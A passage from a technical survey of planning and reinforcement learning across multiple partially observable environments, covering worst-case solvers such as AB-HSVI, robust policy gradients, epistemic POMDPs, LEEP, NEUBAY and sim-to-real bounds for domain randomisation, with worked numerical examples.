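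To see how randomising solves this problem, suppose the long route earned 2 in calm weather instead of 4. The test policy would then earn 7.8 in calm weather and −3.6 in wind. The two policies' lines cross at $p\approx0.43$, where both have the value 2.87. On its own, the long route guarantees only 2 and the test policy only −3.6. But a robot that picks the test policy with probability 0.15 and the long route with probability 0.85 averages 2.87 in both calm weather and wind. Brice and colleagues prove that with $n$ environments and a fixed number of steps, an agent never needs to randomise over more than $n$ deterministic policies.

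### Planning from selected belief states

Listing every policy soon becomes impractical as the number of allowed tests grows. If the robot could test up to twice, it would have $2+6^2=38$ deterministic policies. With up to three tests it would have 1,446, and with up to four tests it would have more than two million.

Solvers therefore build alpha-vectors backwards from the last step and discard the useless ones as they go. To make a new vector, a solver picks an action $a$ and, for each observation $o$, an existing vector $\alpha_o$ for the policy to follow afterwards:

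$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',\,o}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o(s').$$

In the route example, if $a$ is the test and the solver chooses the short route's vector after "calm" and the long route's after "windy", the formula with no discounting again gives 8.1 and −3.6. The solver can drop any vector that another vector matches or beats in every state. But $K$ vectors and $|Z|$ observations still allow up to $K^{|Z|}$ combinations for each action, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

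Point-based value iteration limits the number of vectors by keeping only the best one at each of a finite set of belief states. If the set contains only $p=0.1$, the solver keeps the test policy. It then undervalues belief states such as $p=0.02$, where the test policy earns 7.87 and the short route would earn 9.

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) is a point-based method that finds its own belief states. It keeps two bounds on the best value. The alpha-vectors give the lower bound, since each describes a policy the agent could follow. The upper bound starts from an optimistic estimate, such as what the robot in the route example would earn if it could see the weather, which is $10-6p$, or 9.4 at $p=0.1$. HSVI searches forward from the starting belief. At each step it chooses the action with the highest upper bound, so a bound that was too optimistic soon comes down. It follows the observation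 that leads to the belief state where the two bounds are furthest apart. On the way back it updates both bounds. A search stops at depth $t$ once the gap there is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$, because discounting multiplies the effect of an error at that depth on the starting value by $\gamma^t$.

### AB-HSVI: searching from the worst prior

HSVI narrows the gap for one starting belief, which is enough for an average-case problem. For the worst case, Bovy and colleagues (2025) developed adversarial-belief HSVI (AB-HSVI), which chooses a new starting belief before each search. Let $\alpha_i$ be the value of a vector's policy in environment $i$. The algorithm finds the worst prior for its current set of vectors $\Gamma$ by solving a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

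$$\min_{w,\,v}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,\alpha_i\le v\ \text{ for every }\alpha\in\Gamma,\qquad w_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

A second linear program, the dual of this one, finds the probabilities $y_\alpha$ with which the agent should draw its policies:

$$\max_{y,\,v}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\alpha\in\Gamma} y_\alpha\,\alpha_i\ge v\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad y_\alpha\ge0,\qquad \sum_{\alpha\in\Gamma} y_\alpha=1.$$

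The two programs have the same optimal $v$, which would be 2.87 in the altered route example. There, the first program would return a wind probability of 0.43, and the second would return probabilities of 0.15 for the test policy and 0.85 for the long route.

AB-HSVI stops when the gap between its bounds at the current worst prior is below $\varepsilon$. This is enough to solve the worst-case problem. The randomised policy guarantees $v$ in every environment, and no policy can have a worst-case value above the upper bound at that prior, because nature could always choose that prior.

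Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover on a grid looks for valuable rocks. In their version, the environments differ in which rocks are valuable. On a 3-by-3 grid with one valuable rock, the algorithm took 2.1 times the total time needed to solve each environment separately when there were two environments, 17.7 times with three, and 65 times with four.

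The number of environments was the main cause of the extra time, but not the only one. With two valuable rocks out of three, which also makes three environments, the factor was only 5.5. The rocks' distance from the rover's starting point also mattered. On a 4-by-4 grid with two rocks, the algorithm converged in 131 seconds when the rocks were near and in 1,589 seconds when they were far away.

They also generated random versions of the bird conservation problem. AB-HSVI took 34 minutes on one version with three population levels, three actions and three experts who disagreed about both transitions and observations. With five population levels, it did not converge within an hour. But of 100 random three-level problems in which the experts agreed about observations, it solved 65 in less than 30 seconds each.

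The extra time produced a more robust policy. On RockSample, its worst-case value was close to what the agent could achieve if it knew the environment, and far above the worst-case value of planning for the wrong environment.

Brice and colleagues compute exact solutions for a fixed number of steps. For each belief history, their algorithm collects the lists of values that deterministic policies can achieve across the environments and discards any list that another one beats. They report that it is generally faster than the AB-HSVI tool. On one two-step robot navigation problem, it took 0.02 seconds and AB-HSVI took 304 seconds. It also solved a five-step RockSample problem with 35 environments and 574 states in 13 minutes. The main obstacle to solving larger problems is the number of steps, and the longest problem the algorithm solved had seven.

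### Improving a controller in its worst environment

Neither method is suitable for thousands of environments. The algorithm in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* can handle them because it looks for a good finite-state controller rather than the best possible policy. It picks the number of memory nodes by solving a few sample environments, starts from an arbitrary controller, and then repeats two steps until its time runs out:

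1. It finds the environment $M_k$ in which the current controller has its lowest value.
2. It changes the controller's probabilities a little in the direction that most improves its value in $M_k$.

If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the controller's probabilities and $J_M(\theta)$ for its value in environment $M$, each update has the form

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\lambda_k\,\nabla J_{M_k}(\theta_k),$$

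with a step size $\lambda_k$ that shrinks over time. In practice the algorithm makes ten such updates before it looks for the worst environment again.

In the altered route example, let $y$ be the probability of choosing the test policy over the long route. The robot earns $2+5.8y$ in calm weather and $4-7.6y$ in wind. At $y=0$ calm weather is the worst environment, so the update increases $y$. A step size of 0.05 takes $y$ to 0.29, where the value in wind is 1.80, lower than the starting worst-case value of 2. Wind is now the worst environment, so the next update reduces $y$. With a step size of 0.02, this update takes $y$ to 0.138 and raises the worst-case value to 2.80, close to the optimum of 2.87. Because the worst-case value can fall along the way, the algorithm keeps the best controller it has found and returns it at the end. With larger controllers, the algorithm may also get stuck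 at a policy that small changes can't improve, so the controller it returns isn't guaranteed to be near the optimum.

Finding the worst environment is the difficult part when there are many. The algorithm merges transitions that are the same in several environments. For a fixed controller, this produces a single MDP in which the only remaining choice is which environment's version of each transition applies. PAYNT, a formal verification tool, searches this MDP for the worst environment. Merging allows it to evaluate whole groups of environments at once. If no mix of transitions from different environments in a group can push the value below a certain level, then no single environment in the group can either.

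The experiments covered six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 POMDPs each. The baselines could not handle the full sets, so they used ten randomly chosen POMDPs. One baseline applied ordinary gradient ascent to the uniform average of the ten. The robust method ran once on the same ten and once on the full set, with a one-hour limit each time. The table gives worst-case values relative to the robust method, averaged over ten random selections; numbers below 1 are worse.

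| Problem | POMDPs in full set | Uniform average, judged on the ten | Uniform average, judged on full set | Robust method trained on ten, judged on full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
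| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The column for the ten POMDPs gives the fairest comparison of the two objectives, because both methods used the same environments and the same kind of update. Optimising the average gave a lower worst-case value in all six problems, by a small margin in three and by 39% in DPM. The full-set results also depend on how many environments each method could use.

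On Avoid, the robust method did better over all 1,600 environments when it trained on only ten of them than when it trained on all of them. Searching 1,600 environments of 13,000 states each may have left too little of the hour to improve the controller. A stronger POMDP solver, SAYNT, also optimised the uniform average and beat the robust method on Network, with 1.05 on the ten POMDPs and 1.07 on the full set. SAYNT did very badly on Avoid, but the experimenters replaced any run that timed out with a random policy, so its low scores may partly reflect a lack of time.

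In one detailed run on Obstacles(8,5), SAYNT's policy had a better average over the ten environments than the policy from gradient ascent but a worse minimum. One would expect this pattern when a solver is good at optimizing the average but the worst case is what matters.

Verification also improved results in a separate test, which compared improving the controller in the worst environment each time with improving it in a random one. Random selection worked almost as well on Network. On DPM its results were much lower and varied widely during training, presumably because a random choice among 131,000 environments seldom selects one that the controller handles badly.

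All these problems are simulations with discrete states. In AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot, the first author, notes that real deployments will have to handle continuous quantities and suggests scaling up with neural networks. Hudák and colleagues have since scaled up this way, training a network and extracting a controller from it.

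### Learning a controller from a sampling planner

At each step, many practical planners for large POMDPs simulate a sample of possible futures from the current belief state and choose an action, rather than computing a policy in advance. This scales well but gives no guarantee before deployment. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a planner as a teacher and verifies the policy that a learner builds from its answers.

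Their method, CPLUS, adapts L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite automaton from queries. The learner queries the planner for the action it would take after various histories and builds a controller that matches the outputs. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that this controller keeps the system safe. If the probability is above the required threshold, CPLUS returns the controller. Otherwise, Storm supplies a set of unsafe runs, and the learner searches them for a point where the controller and the planner would take different actions. It adds the history up to that point to its table and builds a new controller. If there is no such point, the planner's own behaviour isn't safe enough, and CPLUS reports failure.

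In their example, a robot on a small grid moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. The probability that it stays on the grid and avoids certain cells must be above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. Storm computes a probability of $0.9^4\approx0.66$ that it makes four successful moves and leaves the grid. The learner's next controller has four nodes. It moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells forever, and it is safe with probability $0.9^3=0.729$.

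CPLUS did best on problems whose controllers need many nodes but are otherwise simple. In one problem, a robot that can't tell the cells of a corridor apart has to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. But on random 20-by-20 grids with a required safety probability above 0.5, PAYNT found a one-node controller in four of five cases, and CPLUS failed in all five. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several such tools side by side.

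The method takes a single POMDP, so when the hidden state includes the unknown environment, its guarantee is an average over the prior. If a policy fails with probability at most $\delta$ on average, its failure probability in environment $i$ is at most $\delta/w_i$, where $w_i$ is that environment's prior probability, since otherwise that environment alone would push the average above $\delta$. With five equally likely environments, an average success probability of 0.99 guarantees at least 0.95 in each. With a hundred, the same average guarantees nothing about any single environment.

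### What no solver can do, and what takes too long

Over an infinite horizon, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy exceeds the threshold. This holds with a single environment and with discounting. For safety, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy keeps a system safe forever with probability above a threshold, then some finite-state controller does too. A computer could therefore check all controllers in order of size and eventually find a suitable one if it existed. The difficulty is that if none exists, the search never ends.

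Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards far in the future add little to the total. A planner can cut the problem off after $k$ steps and ignore the rest, which is worth at most a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the largest possible total. With $\gamma=0.95$, this fraction falls to 1% after 90 steps. After seven steps, the longest horizon for which Brice and colleagues report an exact solution, it is still 70%.

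The problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps, and Brice and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment POMDPs, as it is for ordinary ones. Not knowing the environment therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class, but it can make the problem slower to solve in practice, as the AB-HSVI timings show.

Some kinds of uncertainty are easier to handle. Suppose a sensor either reveals the exact state or gives no reading, and the environments differ only in how often it works. Bovy and colleagues (2026) show that planning for the least reliable sensor is then enough, because more frequent readings can't reduce the value of the resulting policy.

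Computing a policy remains hard even when the controller's size is limited. For a single POMDP, the best controller of a given size need not randomise, and deciding whether one reaches a given value is NP-complete. With several environments, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, because a worst-case policy usually has to randomise and may have to remember the result. For example, suppose an agent that sees nothing must go left twice in one environment and right twice in the other. If it tosses a coin once and remembers the outcome, it succeeds with probability 0.5 in both. If it has to toss again for the second move, it can guarantee at most 0.25.

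More is computable when the goal is to succeed with probability 1 and the agent can see everything except which environment it is in. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) proves that deciding whether one policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete. The corresponding problem for general POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete, so it requires exponential time in the worst case. The difference arises because the environment is fixed, so once an observation rules one out, it stays ruled out, whereas an agent in a general POMDP can know its position and then lose track of it. The policy may still need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

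*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a deck of cards to explain the difference between probability 1 and a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Someone has removed one card, and the player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired before naming the missing card. Every card that appears rules out one possibility, so a player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared is right with probability 1. If someone has instead added a second copy of a card, no draw rules anything out. The player can name the card that has appeared most often, and drawing for longer can make an error as unlikely as desired but never impossible. The robot's weather test is like the deck with the extra card, because repeated independent tests could make the robot nearly certain of the weather but never completely certain.

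| Question, over an unlimited number of steps | Hidden environment, visible state | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach the goal with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| What is the best success probability, approximately? | Computable in double exponential space | Undecidable |

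When the state is visible and the number of environments is fixed, the two questions about probability 1 can be answered in polynomial time. These results extend to more complicated goals, such as visiting some state infinitely often. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) covers the probability 1 case for a broad class of these goals, many of which are undecidable for POMDPs.

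Guarantees of probability 1 also have a practical advantage in these models, because whether they can be achieved depends on which transitions are possible in each environment and not on their exact probabilities. Modelling a true probability of 0.4 as 0.3 doesn't change the answer, but rounding 0.001 down to 0 may.

### Guarantees from a run that stops early

Runs on large problems seldom finish, but AB-HSVI's lower bound is valid at any time. After an hour on a 5-by-5 RockSample problem with three distant rocks, the lower bound was 8.15 and the gap was 5.34. The best worst-case value is therefore between 8.15 and 13.49, and the user already has a policy that guarantees 8.15. This guarantee applies to the randomised policy from the second linear program, and an agent that always follows the most likely policy in the mixture may do worse. The vectors from an ordinary HSVI run also provide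 valid lower bounds at every prior, so putting them into the linear programs gives a worst-case guarantee too, though it may be weak because the search did not try to close the gap at the worst prior.

The robust gradient method returns a controller and its worst-case value over the whole set of environments. That value is also valid whenever the run stops, provided the last search for the worst environment was complete. The method doesn't give an upper bound on the best achievable worst-case value, so the user can't tell how much better another controller might be.

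Searching only some of the environments gives no guarantee, because any of the remaining ones could lower the worst-case value. In the detailed run on Obstacles(8,5), the robust method trained a controller on ten environments. The controller's worst-case value was −149 on those ten and −220 over the full set of about 12,000.

A valid lower bound can also be too low to be useful. On the random 5-by-5 grids, Storm's own planning method explored nearly 18 million belief states on average and ended with a guaranteed safety probability of 0. PAYNT took a few milliseconds per grid to find a one-node controller with a safety probability above 0.5.

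## Training neural policies across many environments

The solvers described so far need a complete model of every candidate environment. Someone training a neural network often has only a few hundred game levels, a simulator with adjustable settings, or a log of what a real robot did. The network must then perform well in environments that were not in its training data. This makes the problem a POMDP, even if the network observes the whole state at every step.

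### Hidden state in a fully observed task

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robotic zookeeper that feeds otters and has trained in a limited number of zoos. To find the otters, it can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. With enough training, the robot reads every map from the training zoos perfectly, so using the map is the best policy in all of them. But it will misread some maps of new zoos, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, looking through the windows is the better policy there.

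The map gives the otters' location, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But many ways of reading maps fit the training data, and the robot doesn't know which one is correct. It is therefore uncertain where the otters are, just as it would be without a map.

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. To build it, one updates a prior over possible MDPs on the training data and uses the posterior probabilities as weights in the product construction. The states are pairs $(M,s)$, and the agent sees the ordinary state $s$ but not the MDP $M$. Each $M$ describes all zoos at once, including a way of reading any map.

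Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in $M$. If the true MDP was itself drawn from the prior, then

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid\text{training data}\big],$$

so the policy's value in the epistemic POMDP is exactly its expected reward at test time. The proof follows directly from the definitions. The result is an average-case guarantee, and it depends on a well-specified prior. That is hard to check for a neural network, whose prior is usually implicit in its architecture and training method.

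The best policy for the epistemic POMDP may not be best in any of the possible MDPs. The route example has this property. A robot that knew the weather would never run the test, but testing is the best policy when it knows only that the probability of wind is 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in all but a tiny fraction of the possible environments and still do worse on average than random actions, if it performs badly enough in the rest.

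### Guessing the same image repeatedly

To show the effect in practice, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a task with several steps. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset and guesses which of ten labels is correct. The episode ends if the guess is correct. Otherwise the agent receives a reward of −1 and must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

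A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning method, was trained to label 10,000 images. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. An agent that guessed at random after its first error did better, as did one that tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three agents performed equally well on the training images.

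Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new images. An agent that repeats its errors loses 20 on each of the other 10%, or 2 per image on average. Guessing at random after the first error reduces the average loss to about 0.88. Trying each remaining label once reduces it to 0.5, even if their order is no better than chance.

DQN didn't learn to do this because it treats the task as an MDP, and every MDP has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. Repeating a guess does no harm on the training images, because the first guess is right.

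An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already guessed, but it can randomise. With no discounting, it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's posterior probability. If two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it should guess the more likely one 75% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent that remembers its last guess.

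The randomness has to be in the right places. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent makes a series of left and right turns. The goal is at the far left in one environment and at the far right in the other. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right with equal probability at the first turn and then keeps going the same way, so it reaches the goal on half its attempts. If there are 20 turns and the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each turn after the first, it succeeds on fewer than 7% of attempts. A common training technique can cause this problem because it rewards a policy for being random everywhere.

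### LEEP and later work

It is impractical to compute a posterior over whole games that an agent plays from images. Ghosh and colleagues approximated one in an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). LEEP draws several random samples from the training levels, with repetition, and treats each sample as one possible version of the game. It trains one policy $\pi_i$ on each sample by minimising

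$$L(\pi_i)=L_{\text{RL}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The second uses KL, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to penalize differing from a combined policy $\bar\pi$. For each action, $\bar\pi$ takes the highest probability any policy gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. If two policies go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 and otherwise go right, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left with probability 0.53. LEEP therefore acts decisively where its policies agree and almost at random where they disagree strongly.

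The experiments compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. LEEP trained four policies on 200 levels of each game. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score, unlike LEEP's, fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from.

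Training several policies without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less than LEEP did, so LEEP's gain did not come only from having an ensemble. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few samples approximate the posterior only crudely. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can learn to randomise when unsure, but not to rule out what has already failed.

Later work added memory. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Most offline methods are conservative and penalise actions missing from the data. Many can be understood as optimising performance in the worst or nearly the worst environment that fits the data, while Ni and colleagues optimise average performance over a posterior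 on environments.

They illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. A method with a large enough penalty always plays the first. Their agent has 100 plays, so it briefly tries the second machine and then stays with whichever seems better. Compared with always playing the first, it earns slightly less if the second machine is worse and much more if the second is clearly better.

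The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of models of the environment, uses the ensemble as the posterior, and trains a policy with memory on simulated runs. Without a penalty, an agent tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. NEUBAY limits this by running long simulations, in which discounting reduces the weight of the estimated value at the end of a run. With $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. But simulations become less accurate as they get longer, so NEUBAY stops a run when the models' predictions differ too much.

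On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative methods overall and set records on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of situations. This is roughly consistent with the slot machine example, since there is more to gain from trying new actions when the actions in the data were poor.

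### Domain randomisation and memory

Robotics engineers often create their own range of environments. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new values for settings such as friction, mass or wind at the start of each training episode. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, point out that this setup is a latent MDP. The designer chooses the probability of each environment, often by making all values in a range equally likely.

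As in the grid with the hidden obstacle, a policy with memory can work out which environment it is in, for example by pushing an object and seeing how far it slides. Engineers therefore often train recurrent networks, as OpenAI did in 2018 for a robot hand that handles objects. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) also uses the latent MDP formulation, to reduce vibration in a vehicle's powertrain.

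Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example in which memory is essential. A system has a single number $x_t$ as its state, and the controller must keep it near zero by choosing an input $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{ or }\ a=-1.1.$$

Without control, the magnitude of $x$ grows by 10% at each step in both cases, but for $a=-1.1$ its sign also alternates. A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t=k\,x_t$, which works only if $|a+k|<1$. This requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 for $a=1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for $a=-1.1$, so no single $k$ works for both.

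The controller $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which remembers one earlier state, stabilises both systems. Without control, either system multiplies $x$ by $a^2=1.21$ over two steps, so a correction based on the previous state has the right sign whether $a$ is positive or negative. With this controller, $x$ eventually shrinks by about 15% per step in both systems. The controller does not identify which system it is in, so memory can help a policy even without identifying the environment.

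### How far the policy can fall short in the real environment

Chen and colleagues asked how well a policy from domain randomisation does in the real environment without any further training. They measure the *sim-to-real gap*,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where $V^*_{\text{real}}$ is the reward of the best policy for an agent that knows the real environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, the gap can be at most $H$. Their main theorems assume that the agent sees the full state and that there are finitely many states and actions. They also have three more demanding premises:

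- The real environment is one of those the simulator can produce. A later section covers what happens when it isn't.
- Training finds the best policy with memory for the average over the simulator's environments.
- In every environment, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it tries to.

Suppose there are $n$ environments and that any two of them are distinguishable. This means that some action in some state has next-state probabilities that differ by at least $\delta$ in total. With $S$ the number of states, the gap is then at most of order

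$$\frac{D\,n^3\,\log(nH)\,\log^2(SnH/\delta)}{\delta^4}.$$

This bound grows with the horizon only as the cube of $\log H$. If some environments are too similar to tell apart, the bound is of order $D\sqrt{n^3H\log(nH)}$, which grows roughly as the square root of $H$, so the gap per step still goes to zero as the run gets longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy there are sets of environments in which its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DnH}$, so no method can avoid the square root in general.

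The proof relies only on the trained policy doing at least as well on average as a simple policy that tries informative actions until it has ruled out all but one environment, then behaves optimally for that one. If the simple policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every environment, the trained policy's average gap is also at most $C$. As with the average failure probabilities earlier, dividing by an environment's weight, here $1/n$, limits the gap in any one environment to $nC$.

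The weather test shows why $C$ can grow so slowly. If the robot picks the wrong environment, it may lose up to $H$, so it needs an error probability of about $1/H$. Starting from even odds, the error probability falls to just under one in a thousand once the robot has four more reports of one kind of weather than of the other, which takes about 6 tests on average. With eight more, it falls to just under one in a million, which takes about 11 tests. A horizon a thousand times as long therefore only about doubles the number of tests.

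Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) tightened the first bound accordingly in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*. They recalculated how many observations the simple policy needs and removed $H$ from the squared logarithm. The gap then grows in proportion to $\log H$ rather than $(\log H)^3$.

These results explain why domain randomisation can work, but they are far too loose to certify a particular robot. With ten environments, $D=10$, and the unspecified constant in the square-root bound set to 1, the bound doesn't fall below the trivial limit of $H$ until the run has about 1.7 million steps. The factor $1/\delta^4$ can also make the bound for distinguishable environments loose. A weather test that was right only 55% of the time would have $\delta=0.2$, which makes this factor 625.

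Real simulators usually vary settings continuously, so no episode is likely to match the real environment exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that a policy has similar values in environments close to the real one. Their bound then divides by the probability that the simulator draws such an environment. If the simulator varies ten settings independently and "close" covers a tenth of each range, that probability is $10^{-10}$. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the real environment, but weakens the guarantee if they do.

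A policy can also do well on average but badly in a rare environment. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5 per step. A second action earns less than 0.25 in all environments but one, where it earns 1. If there are more than about four times as many environments as steps, the optimal policy for the average never tries the second action, so it loses half the available reward in the exceptional environment. *SPiDR* (2025) similarly points out that a policy can respect a safety limit on average over the randomised simulators and still exceed it on the real system.

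It is also hard to guarantee that training finds the best policy. According to the work on powertrains, constant changes to the simulator make it harder for an agent to learn an effective policy from scratch. Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient-based training finds the best controller of a given memory length for a sample of linear systems, provided that the systems are similar enough and that training starts from a controller that already stabilises all of them and has a cost at most eight times the optimum. They propose finding this starting controller by gradually lengthening its memory. They acknowledge that the similarity condition may exclude systems that a single controller could stabilise.

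Their setting has continuous inputs, as most robots do, but their theorem is about training and doesn't bound the sim-to-real gap. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which applies domain randomisation to balancing a pole on a cart, reports that all known bounds on that gap assume, at a minimum, that the set of actions is finite.

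### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The remaining premise, that the agent can always get back to any state, rules out permanent mistakes. Without this premise, a robot could have to choose between a left and a right path, both too steep to climb back up. One leads to a workplace where the robot earns 1 per step, and the other to a pit where it earns nothing. The workplace is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B, and the robot can't tell from the top which environment it is in.

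If the robot goes left with probability $q$, it chooses wrongly with probability $1-q$ in A and $q$ in B. One of these is at least 0.5, so in one of the environments it loses at least half the available reward on average. That loss is about 50 over 100 steps and 5,000 over 10,000 steps, so the gap grows linearly with $H$. Falling into the pit reveals which environment the robot is in, but by then the robot can no longer use that information.

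If the pit has a ladder that takes ten steps to climb, a wrong choice wastes a little over ten steps, however long the run is. $D$ appears in the bounds because it limits the number of steps needed to recover from a mistake. Chen and colleagues prove the linear gap with a version that has $n$ paths, only one of which leads to a reward. A robot that picks a path at random loses a fraction $1-1/n$ of the available reward.

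Their result shows that the gap can be linear without this premise, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose there is no ladder, but the robot can run a test at the top that takes one step and identifies the environment correctly 85% of the time. It repeats the test until one answer leads by four. Over 1,000 steps, it loses about 7 on average, counting the small risk of ending up in the pit, compared with 500 if it had to guess. So a trap is much less of a problem if the agent can learn enough before it has to commit.

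A policy will learn this caution only if the simulator contains the trap. If a simulated robot gets up undamaged after every fall, the policy could learn to test the floor's grip by slipping on it. This would be an efficient way to identify the environment in the simulator, but it could damage a real robot.

The slot-machine agent would have a similar weakness in other settings. Trying the unknown machine costs it at most a few payouts, because it can always go back to the other one. But an action may be missing from a robot's records because the operators knew it was dangerous. An ensemble of models trained on those records would then make uncertain predictions about the action, but give the robot no particular reason to avoid it.

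### Fitting the simulator to recorded data

Data recorded from the real system can improve domain randomisation, but uniform weighting makes no use of it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore study *offline domain randomisation*, which fits a probability distribution over the simulator's settings to recorded transitions, then trains a policy on simulators drawn from that distribution.

They prove that a Gaussian distribution fitted in this way converges to the true settings as the data grows. The theorem assumes that the true settings are within the simulator's range, that the transitions are independent samples, and that no other distribution over settings would predict the same transitions everywhere.

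With enough data, the real environment gets a weight of at least some fixed $\alpha$, such as one half, instead of $1/n$. The same argument then gives a gap of $C/\alpha$ instead of $nC$, so the bounds improve by a factor proportional to $n$. The table shows how the bounds depend on $n$ and $H$.

| Simulated environments | Uniform weights | Weights fitted to enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, distinguishable | $n^3\log(nH)$ | $n^2\log(nH)$ |
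| Finite, possibly too similar to tell apart | $\sqrt{n^3H\log(nH)}$ | $\sqrt{nH\log(nH)}$ |

The theorems don't establish how much data is enough. With too little data, the fitted distribution can become very narrow around the wrong settings, and the policy then trains in almost no environments like the real one. To prevent this, Fickinger and colleagues modified DROPO, an existing fitting method, by adding a reward for keeping the distribution wide.

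They tested both versions on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses, the largest of them 167 kg. With 20 recorded runs, the combined error of the estimates was 6.19 kg for the original version and 1.44 kg for the new one. With 40 runs, the errors were 3.35 kg and 2.28 kg. The new version was better both times, but its error rose when it had twice as much data, so these differences may be partly chance. The experiment did not test how well a policy trained on the estimates performs.

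The records must also cover the situations in which the candidate environments differ. A robot that has always taken the long route has no data on how wind affects travel on the short one. More trips along the long route can make the fitted distribution very precise about what the robot has already done, but they won't show whether the short route is safe.

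## Checking a trained policy against an explicit model

Training can produce a good network without showing how badly it does in its worst environment. An engineer who has a complete model of every candidate environment can replace the network with a controller whose value a computer can calculate, or keep the network and block its unsafe actions while it runs.

### Finite and infinite memory

Suppose the robot with two routes may repeat its weather test, with independent errors. A five-node controller tests until one report leads the other by two, then takes the short route if "calm" is ahead and the long route if "windy" is ahead. Three nodes keep track of the lead and two choose a route. Let $v_0$, $v_c$ and $v_w$ be the expected future reward in calm weather when the reports are level, when "calm" is one ahead and when "windy" is one ahead. Then

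$$v_0=-1+0.85\,v_c+0.15\,v_w,\qquad v_c=-1+0.85\times10+0.15\,v_0,\qquad v_w=-1+0.85\,v_0+0.15\times4.$$

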